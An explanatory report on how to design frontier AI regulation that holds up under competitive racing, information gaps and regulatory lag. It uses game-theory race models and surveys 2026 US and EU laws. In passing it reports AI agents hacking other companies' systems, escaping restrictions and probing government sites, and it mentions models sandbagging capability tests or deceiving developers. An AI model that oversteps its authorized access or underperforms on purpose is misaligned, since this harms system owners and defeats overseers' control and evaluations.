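# Designing AI regulation that holds under competition, information gaps and fast change: whether good intentions are enough

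## What AI regulation is meant to do and which rules exist

Regulation of advanced AI consists of the laws that govern how companies train, test and release AI models, and the public bodies that apply those laws. Its newest branch covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that train them, known as developers. Legislators who write these rules are mostly concerned with severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems on its own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

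Almost everyone involved says they want protection from such events. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that executives of six companies signed a White House accord on safety controls on September 29, 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), both lead sponsors promised to protect the public from catastrophic risk. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party auditing. He also said he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). California's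 legislators counted on developers' employees, too, to disclose safety concerns, and protected those who do.

Yet by the day of the signing, two of the six companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) hacked into other companies' systems, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nothing suggests that either company wanted this. The question is why such a widely shared wish might still fail to produce rules that work.

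### Why wanting safety may not produce it

An externality is harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the smoke neighbors breathe when a household saves money by burning damp firewood. AI developers can create externalities too. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a developer $20 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The month would save society an expected $50 million (0.005 × $10 billion), well above its cost. But if courts and customers would make the developer bear only a tenth of the damage, the month would save the developer only $5 million, leaving it $15 million worse off. Its managers can sincerely want safety and still struggle to justify the extra testing to their investors.

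Competition makes the extra month of testing even harder to defend, because a developer that takes it gives its rivals a month's lead. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. A common rule can help because it makes all developers wait.

Whoever enforces that rule has to know whether developers waited and what they found. But developers know more about their models than regulators do, a problem called information asymmetry. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that developers run most of the tests on their own models, which makes each of them both creator and main assessor. Honesty narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a developer that wrongly believes its tests are adequate will pass that mistake on to the regulator.

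Regulators who cannot observe danger directly use a proxy, something they can measure in place of what they care about. A bartender, for example, cannot measure maturity and checks date of birth instead, so a sensible seventeen-year-old is refused a drink and a reckless forty-year-old is served. Frontier AI rules commonly use the amount of computation that went into training a model. A safety framework, the document in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks, can also become a proxy if officials check only that it exists.

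Regulatory lag is the time between a change in technology and the enforcement of rules fitted to it. Rental scooters, for example, covered the sidewalks of many cities before city councils had decided where people could ride or park them. The FRONTIER Act gives an idea of how long the lag can be. It would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside assessor, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first license to hire someone. If both used all their time, about eighteen months would pass between enactment and the first required hiring, not counting the time to process an application.

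### Collingridge's dilemma and the evidence dilemma

Faster legislatures would shorten the lag but would not remove its deeper cause, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will need controlling. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early royal commission in Britain thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The larger consequences became visible only once towns and working lives had come to depend on driving.

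Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options they could still reverse, whose mistakes would show early and be easy to correct. He did not conclude that society needed better forecasts.

Collingridge's dilemma is a matter of degree, since regulators always know something early on and can always change something late. That leaves room for useful early rules. With frontier AI, though, the early and late phases may overlap. Businesses build on a new model within months, before researchers have understood its predecessor. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies, so Collingridge's advice about reversible choices is hard to follow in that case.

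Writers on AI policy now call a version of Collingridge's problem the "evidence dilemma." The term appears in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer. Both reports argue that AI changes so quickly that legislators who respond early risk entrenching policies that do not work, while those who delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change before anyone understood it. The evidence dilemma adds the risk that a premature law can also become hard to change.

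Waiting for evidence also has a downside, since the evidence may come from harmful incidents. Ziosi and her co-authors observe that in the year after California passed its frontier law, several risks went from hypothetical to documented, as models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. These incidents provide better evidence than legislators had in 2025.

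California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is mainly meant to produce information. It follows the "trust but verify" approach first outlined in the state's own *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get the means to test their claims. The hope is that later laws can then be based on better evidence. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

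The approach eases the evidence dilemma, because a disclosure duty that works badly is easy to revise. But disclosure is further along than verification. Developers can publish a framework as soon as the law takes effect, whereas verification needs people who can tell a good safety test from a poor one. The Carnegie writers concede that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Qualified people are scarce, and the same few move between organizations. Of the report's thirteen writers, one has since joined the state's emergency office, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Until verification catches up, SB 53 depends heavily on the good intentions of the companies it covers.

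### The main rules in December 2026

Six instruments make up most of the AI regulation that exists or is close to existing in Europe and the United States. One is voluntary, and another is still a bill.

| Rule | Status and date | Who enforces or oversees | Core duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force; duties apply since August 2, 2025, enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | Document the model; for models with "systemic risk," also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents |
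| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State attorney general | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Disclose safety practices; report incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in 2026; yearly audits start in 2028 | State authorities, with outside auditors | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; undergo a yearly independent audit |
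| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | Nobody | Set up internal controls, an internal review team, outside evaluation and a board committee |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee, under revision | Commerce Department; U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; undergo a yearly audit; for the largest developers, continuous outside assessment |

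The three state laws are very similar by design. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Kern said that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, and that she therefore expected industry to resist a federal law on the same model less. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has called the strategy "reverse federalism," in which matching state laws set a national standard before Congress does. The developers may have meant well, and they have knowledge that legislators lack, but their involvement also let regulated companies influence how much the rules would require of them. Illinois went further than the other two states by being the first to require an audit, in which an outside party examines whether a developer does what it claims.

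SB 53 lets a large developer mostly decide for itself which risks are acceptable, then requires it to follow the framework it has published. By contrast, under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must reduce that risk regardless of what its own framework contains, and the Commission can dispute whether it has done enough.

The White House Accord, a one-page document, is at the other end. Signatories undertake to monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, work with an independent outside evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for fixing what the others find. These commitments cover much of what an audit law would require. But the accord sets no common auditor or test method, Business Standard noted, so each company can choose its own. It is not legally enforceable and does not apply to non-signatories.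 Satya Nadella of Microsoft and the Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. President Trump called the accord "morally binding," which accurately describes its force. The text leaves open the possibility that its measures may later become law.

The FRONTIER Act would require similar steps by law. Every developer above the Act's computation threshold would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a loss of control. Large developers would also have to follow a published safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would need a federally licensed verification organization to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate, meaning that the model's expected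 benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

The FRONTIER Act is not yet law. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in Energy and Commerce. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Trahan outlined a rewrite on November 19 that would let stronger state laws stand. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027,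 it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The wish for safety can delay legislation. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January, and Kern suggested that they could press for stronger safeguards then instead of accepting the concessions negotiated in the current Congress. Waiting may produce a better law or none at all, since a Republican president would still have to sign it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), found support in both parties for mandatory rules for frontier AI but called the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

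### The steps in designing a rule

Anyone who writes or judges a rule for frontier AI must make a series of decisions. Each depends on the earlier ones, and good intentions can fail at any of them.

1. Establish why developers need a common rule at all, when many of them already promise to be careful.
2. Decide which developers and which models the rule covers.
3. Write the requirement, meaning what the law obliges a developer to do or to achieve, in terms that an authority can enforce.
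4. Get the information that developers hold, and check whether they comply.
5. Set penalties and liability high enough to change what a developer does.
6. Keep the rule current while the models change.
7. Hold the rule when other states and countries have weaker ones.
8. Where the competitors are rival powers, reach an agreement that each side can verify.

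## Why careful developers struggle to stay careful alone

Whether developers need a common rule depends on what happens when each decides for itself how careful to be. If a developer that wants to be safe can do so on its own, a law adds paperwork but little safety. Economists study such situations as games, in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A small invented example illustrates most of the argument.

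### A game between two firms

Two firms are developing the same kind of AI and competing for a prize of 100, representing the profits of the future market. Each can be careful or fast. If they choose the same speed, they split the prize equally. If only one is fast, it gets 80 and the careful firm gets 20. Each fast firm also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each firm 100 no matter who caused it. Each fast firm therefore lowers the expected result of both firms by 10 each.

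| | Firm B is careful | Firm B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A is careful** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **Firm A is fast** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

If B is careful, A gets 50 by being careful and 70 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 10 by being careful and 30 by being fast. A gets 20 more by being fast either way, so it doesn't have to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 30, although each would have had 50 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm is reckless or misinformed. Each has counted the risk its speed creates for itself and left out only the loss its speed causes the other.

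Firms that value safety more may still go fast. Going fast wins a firm an extra 30 of the prize, but the firm loses a tenth of the value it places on avoiding a disaster. If that value is below 300, it goes fast. A firm that came to see a disaster as twice as bad as before, at 200, would still go fast and would just be less happy with the result. Above 300, it would stay careful whatever its rival did. Good intentions can therefore solve the problem, but only if a firm weighs a disaster at more than three times what the disaster would cost it.

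Both firms also have to feel this way. If only Firm A does, Firm B still goes fast and takes 80 of the prize. The chance of a disaster falls from 20 to 10 percent, but A keeps only a fifth of the market, and its investors may look for new managers who disagree with its caution. A common rule that cost any fast firm more than 20 would keep both firms careful, so neither would have to pay.

In this example a firm can always lower the risk by holding back. Suppose instead that one fast firm is enough to create the whole 20 percent chance of disaster. Against a fast rival, A then gets 50 minus the expected loss from disaster if it is fast, and 20 minus the same expected loss if it is careful. A does better by going fast, however bad the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains the same result for the race to build very advanced AI. The risk appears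 in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, whatever the size of the catastrophe. A developer who argues that someone else will build the technology anyway is making this calculation.

When B is careful, fear of disaster again affects A's choice. If A puts the loss from a disaster above 150, it prefers to stay careful as long as B does. A then needs confidence that B will stay careful, which a common rule could provide.

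### Three models of a race

In reality, there are more than two developers, and each can choose among many levels of care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models any number of teams, each choosing a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth nothing to anyone. How much a losing team gets from a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

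By cutting safety a little, a team improves its chance of winning but makes a win less likely to be worth having. It stops cutting where the two effects balance. When no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, the balance is at

safety = maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

with safety never above 1. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5 and so a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions. A higher maximum capability also makes the race safer, because skill then decides the outcome more than risk-taking does.

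More surprisingly, the chance of disaster in this race rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team can then see how close its rival is, and takes only as much precaution as its lead allows.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed, so the same total resources produce a faster and riskier race.

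Once enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, but that half the time it ends in a catastrophe that costs every firm 200. A firm that was sure to win would still expect to lose 50, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if it drops out while its rival continues, it expects to lose 100, because it would still suffer from a catastrophe. If it stays in with an even chance of winning, it expects to lose only 75. Dziuda gave essentially this explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, saying that firms may as well take part and hope to win.

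In the same model, taking resources away from developers always slows them down but does not always make them safer. When there are few firms, extra resources can lower the risk because the firms can then invest in safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power might therefore reduce risk in a market with many firms but increase it in a market with few.

Both of these models concern development, while *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) looks at release. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe, and each can release it now or test it first. Releasing early reveals for certain whether the product is safe, but if it is unsafe, the firm pays damages, which may cover only part of the harm. Testing avoids the damages but can miss a fault. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market when its rival follows. Because developers build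 their models in similar ways, a fault in one product makes a fault in the other more likely.

In an illustrative case with perfect tests, two firms' products are either both safe or both unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55 percent. A firm with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product and loses 1 from an unsafe one. An early release then loses 0.10 on average (0.45 − 0.55), so the two firms together would do best to test first. But if a first mover can keep 80 percent of the market, going first brings a 45 percent chance of holding an extra 30 percent of the market. That is worth 0.135, more than the expected loss, so both firms release early in what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. If a first mover could keep only 60 percent, going first would be worth 0.045 and both would wait.

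At 70 percent, the advantage is worth 0.09, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that releases alone bears the whole early loss of 0.10, which exceeds its gain. If both release, they share the market and therefore the loss, at 0.05 each, and neither wants to be the one that waited. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. Firms in such a race need heavy penalties less than they need a reason to trust each other.

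Choi and colleagues also found that competition can have the opposite effect. When tests are unreliable and the products are similar, the best test of a firm's product is a rival's release, so each firm would rather let the other go first. In their main comparison, as the chance of an unsafe product increases, firms go from racing, to waiting for each other, to not releasing early at all. They call the middle case insufficient entry, because the firms would earn more together if both experimented. The waiting may be no loss to society, since they find that when the potential harm is large, it is generally best if nobody releases early. Their analysis also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further damage, which is not true of an AI model whose weights are public.

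All three models depend on a large reward for being first. Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect one in AI: early users generate data that improve the product, a better internal model helps to build the next one, and customers find switching troublesome. They also cite research suggesting that the data advantage can be weak when learning levels off quickly. If customers switch easily between AI models, much of the pressure to race goes away.

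### What one careful firm can achieve

The two-firm game is played only once, but actual developers watch each other for years and can respond, which gives them a way to cooperate without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at its own steady rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms can tacitly agree to keep pace with safety research, each threatening to race forever if the other breaks the agreement.

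Whether this works depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, even firms that care only about profit can hold back, and permanent all-out racing is no longer a stable outcome. In between, either racing or restraint can last, and a firm cannot bring about the better outcome just by slowing down. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that slowed for a while against a rival bent on racing earned about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. A firm that only maximizes profit would therefore race, though a well-meaning firm might accept such a loss. Fudenberg and Koh agree that restraint becomes easier to sustain if firms also count the harm to others.

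In Fudenberg and Koh's model, staying careful becomes harder when firms can hide their internal models, because a cheater can build up a lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals made matters worse. The two results are compatible because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take risks, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the same information to catch cheating and respond to it.

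*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much one firm's restraint would achieve if its rivals kept going. The model has three developers and covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present them as estimates. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, set to maximize the three firms' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

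If only one developer slows to that pace, the other two cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as the one the common rule achieves. These results are sensitive to the assumed prize, and a rival may even speed up in response to a small step. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris, they found that when one developer credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit.

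Gan's model also separates two causes of racing, competition for the prize that speed wins and developers' neglect of the risk they create for rivals. If each developer counted the risk its research adds for its rivals as well as itself, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. If developers still ignored the risk to rivals but speed won them no prize, it would fall to 12 percent. Competition for the prize therefore looks like the bigger cause when the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent. When it starts at 25 percent, the neglected risk to rivals explains slightly more of the gap on average.

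In this model, extra safety research lowers risk much less without a speed limit. If every developer raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace. Better safety makes speed less dangerous, so each developer goes faster. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which covers controls and audits but not speed, can lower risk without slowing the race.

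### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, the kind of commitment that might persuade rivals to slow down. A new version, effective February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy is very close to the behavior of the leading team in Armstrong's model, which takes as much precaution as its lead allows.

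The change does not prove that anyone at Anthropic cared less about safety. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. That is a serious argument for dropping the pledge. But a pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, and if it lapses then, the rival has little reason to slow down.

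Large computing bills add to the pressure, because a company needs revenue from new models to pay them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years.

Developers did pause some of their work in the summer of 2026, which at first looks like evidence against the models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training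 environments for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI went further and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

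The two-firm game is too simple, because no firm in it ever holds back, and managers at both companies did halt training. But they did so after incidents in which the companies' own AI agents had escaped their restrictions. After such an incident, moving fast may expose the developer itself to lawsuits, investigations, nervous customers and compromised systems. These harms can occur without a shared catastrophe, so even a firm with no concern for the public would have had reason to stop.

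The shelved release is also consistent with the models. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm keeps a product off the market if tests show it is unsafe, because it would otherwise have to pay damages. Competition distorts an earlier decision, whether to wait for the test results.

Most of the pauses were also short, and a developer that stops part of its training for two weeks loses little ground. The late-September pause was broader and had no fixed end. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. In these pauses, no developer gave up months of progress before anything had gone wrong while a rival caught up, which would be a harder test of good intentions.

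### The calls to slow down together

Leaders of AI developers have described the problem themselves. On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," which, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urges the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

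The two leading companies acted alone on the step that slows them only a little. The first company to limit its pace would lose a great deal, and Amodei asked for others to slow down too. He also wrote that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far developers in democracies can slow down.

Critics suspect that developers' calls for regulation mainly serve to protect established companies and their profits. The models partly support this suspicion. In the two-firm game, both firms gain 20 from a rule that keeps both careful, so self-interest is reason enough to ask for one. Bueno de Mesquita made a similar point to UChicago Harris about public calls for regulation. His model also implies that a market with fewer firms is safer, a conclusion that suits the firms already in it. But a rule can benefit both incumbents and the public. Legislators learn more by checking whether a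 proposed rule would slow its sponsors than by examining the sponsors' motives.

### Whether safety can win customers

Anthropic has long argued for a more optimistic view, which it calls a "race to the top." A developer that shows that its models are safer attracts customers and employees, and rivals copy it to avoid losing them. Competition would then reward care, and a common rule would be less necessary.

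Suppose many customers in the two-firm game prefer the careful firm, so that a fast rival takes only 55 of the prize instead of 80. Against a careful firm, going fast now brings 45 (55 minus the expected disaster cost of 10), which is less than the 50 from staying careful. Against a fast firm, staying careful brings 35 and going fast brings 30. Since care brings more in both cases, both firms stay careful without any law. Choi and colleagues' model contains a related reward. If both firms release early and only one product proves safe, its maker gets the whole market in the next period.

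There is some evidence that developers copy each other's safety commitments. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within about eight months. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators in September 2026 followed the same pattern, but much faster.

The argument works best for risks that customers can see and that would hurt them. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or exceed its instructions. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon, because the bank would bear almost none of the harm and could hardly check the claim. Developers have also mostly copied measures that don't slow them down, and even the company that had hoped to lead by example gave up its pledge to pause.

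### What antitrust law lets developers agree on

Developers that cannot slow down alone might agree to slow down together, but US antitrust law may prevent this. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good motives are a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the ban and did not allow the defense that competition itself was dangerous.

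Agreements to develop something more slowly also have a bad legal history. In 1969 the Justice Department sued four American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired to hold back pollution-control equipment. The companies settled. An agreement to delay dangerous AI would have a better purpose, but a court would still see competitors agreeing to innovate less.

Developers have more room to cooperate on standards. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standards work. Under that rule, a court weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. Developers could probably agree on how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, but an agreement on when to release it, or how much computing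 power to spend on research, would be much harder to defend as a technical standard. Gan, citing Crowell & Moring, notes that even the White House Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, though developers might use the exemption to fix prices or keep newcomers out. An exemption would also allow an agreement without making anyone keep it. In Gan's model, when all developers slow down equally, any one of them can still improve its chance of winning the prize by secretly speeding up. A statute that sets the same limit for every developer addresses both problems, because companies that obey it are not conspiring and a public authority can penalize those that break it.

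## Deciding which developers and models a rule covers

A statute that sets one limit for all developers has to define who counts as a developer. The definition can be overinclusive, covering people the rule has no reason to cover, or underinclusive, leaving out people it should cover. Most rules are a little of both, like the bartender's age check. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that a simple rule can be worth these errors because it is easier to follow and enforce.

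Legislators can decide which frontier AI developers and models a rule covers based on how much computation went into a model, what it can do in tests, how people use it, or which company made it.

### Counting computation

A compute threshold applies a rule to every model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations, known as FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Besides reducing risks and reporting incidents, a developer that crosses the line must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and secure it against attack, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). California's SB 53 starts at 10^26, ten times higher. A standard laptop would need about three million years for that much arithmetic, going by a comparison in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

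Such a line is easy to apply and doesn't require prior agreement on what makes a model dangerous. Developers plan their largest training runs in advance, so they know before they start whether the law will cover the resulting model.

It is not always clear which computation should count toward the total, though. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether to include computation spent on generating artificial training data, or on a run that failed and had to restart. SB 53 counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and reinforcement learning, but does not mention artificial data or failed runs (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model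 in one and not in the other.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and only 2 above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. Many of those models will be well behind the frontier.

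At the same time, the line misses models that become capable in other ways. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below 10^26. Reasoning models also tend to do better when they have longer to think, which takes computation after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing compute-threshold regime attaches any duty to this later computation, called inference.

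### Testing what a model can do

A capability threshold applies once tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use such thresholds in their safety frameworks. Capability is much closer than size to what legislators care about. With a good test, the rule would cover dangerous models and exempt harmless ones, whatever their size.

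If a rule applies only to models with certain capabilities, somebody has to pay to test every model, including the harmless ones, to find out which it covers. A developer cannot know before training whether its model will be covered. The test results can also be wrong. A model may answer written questions about biology well and still be of little use in a laboratory, or it may have an ability that the testers failed to bring out. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that a capability trigger will probably be either vague, like the verdict of an expert panel, or specific enough to manipulate. A developer could train a model for the test or make it underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

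Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers would also have a reason not to look for danger if finding it brought new legal duties. A capability trigger can therefore penalize a developer for testing thoroughly, because that developer would have to comply with the law while one that tested an equally dangerous model carelessly would not.

SB 53 partly avoids this problem by addressing capability later. Whether a developer must write a safety framework depends on computation and revenue, and the framework must then describe the developer's capability thresholds.

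### Regulating use

A use-based rule covers what people do with AI, such as deciding on loans or job applications, whichever model they use. It leaves developers free to experiment and does not become obsolete when training methods change. Leicht recalls that the EU AI Act first dealt mainly with deployed systems, and that legislators added the provisions on general-purpose models late, after the technology had shifted toward such models.

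A use-based rule burdens a very large number of users. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a company advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

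The rule would also miss many of the risks that frontier laws are meant to address. A model can deceive its developer or break into a computer system during training, before it has any customers. After release, a bank that uses the model can hardly detect a dangerous tendency the model acquired in training.

### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This threshold would exclude startups, and a regulator could apply it mostly from company accounts. Legislators would also have to revise it less often, because companies change more slowly than models.

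American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as whole companies. Their products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A regulator who covers the whole company can also deal with dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a stolen training method, a saboteur on the staff or careless internal deployment. This approach also means no one has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

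SB 53 sets thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a short report with each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. Only a "large" developer, whose revenue together with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. The revenue threshold was set partly through bargaining. A California Assembly committee analysis lists its increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

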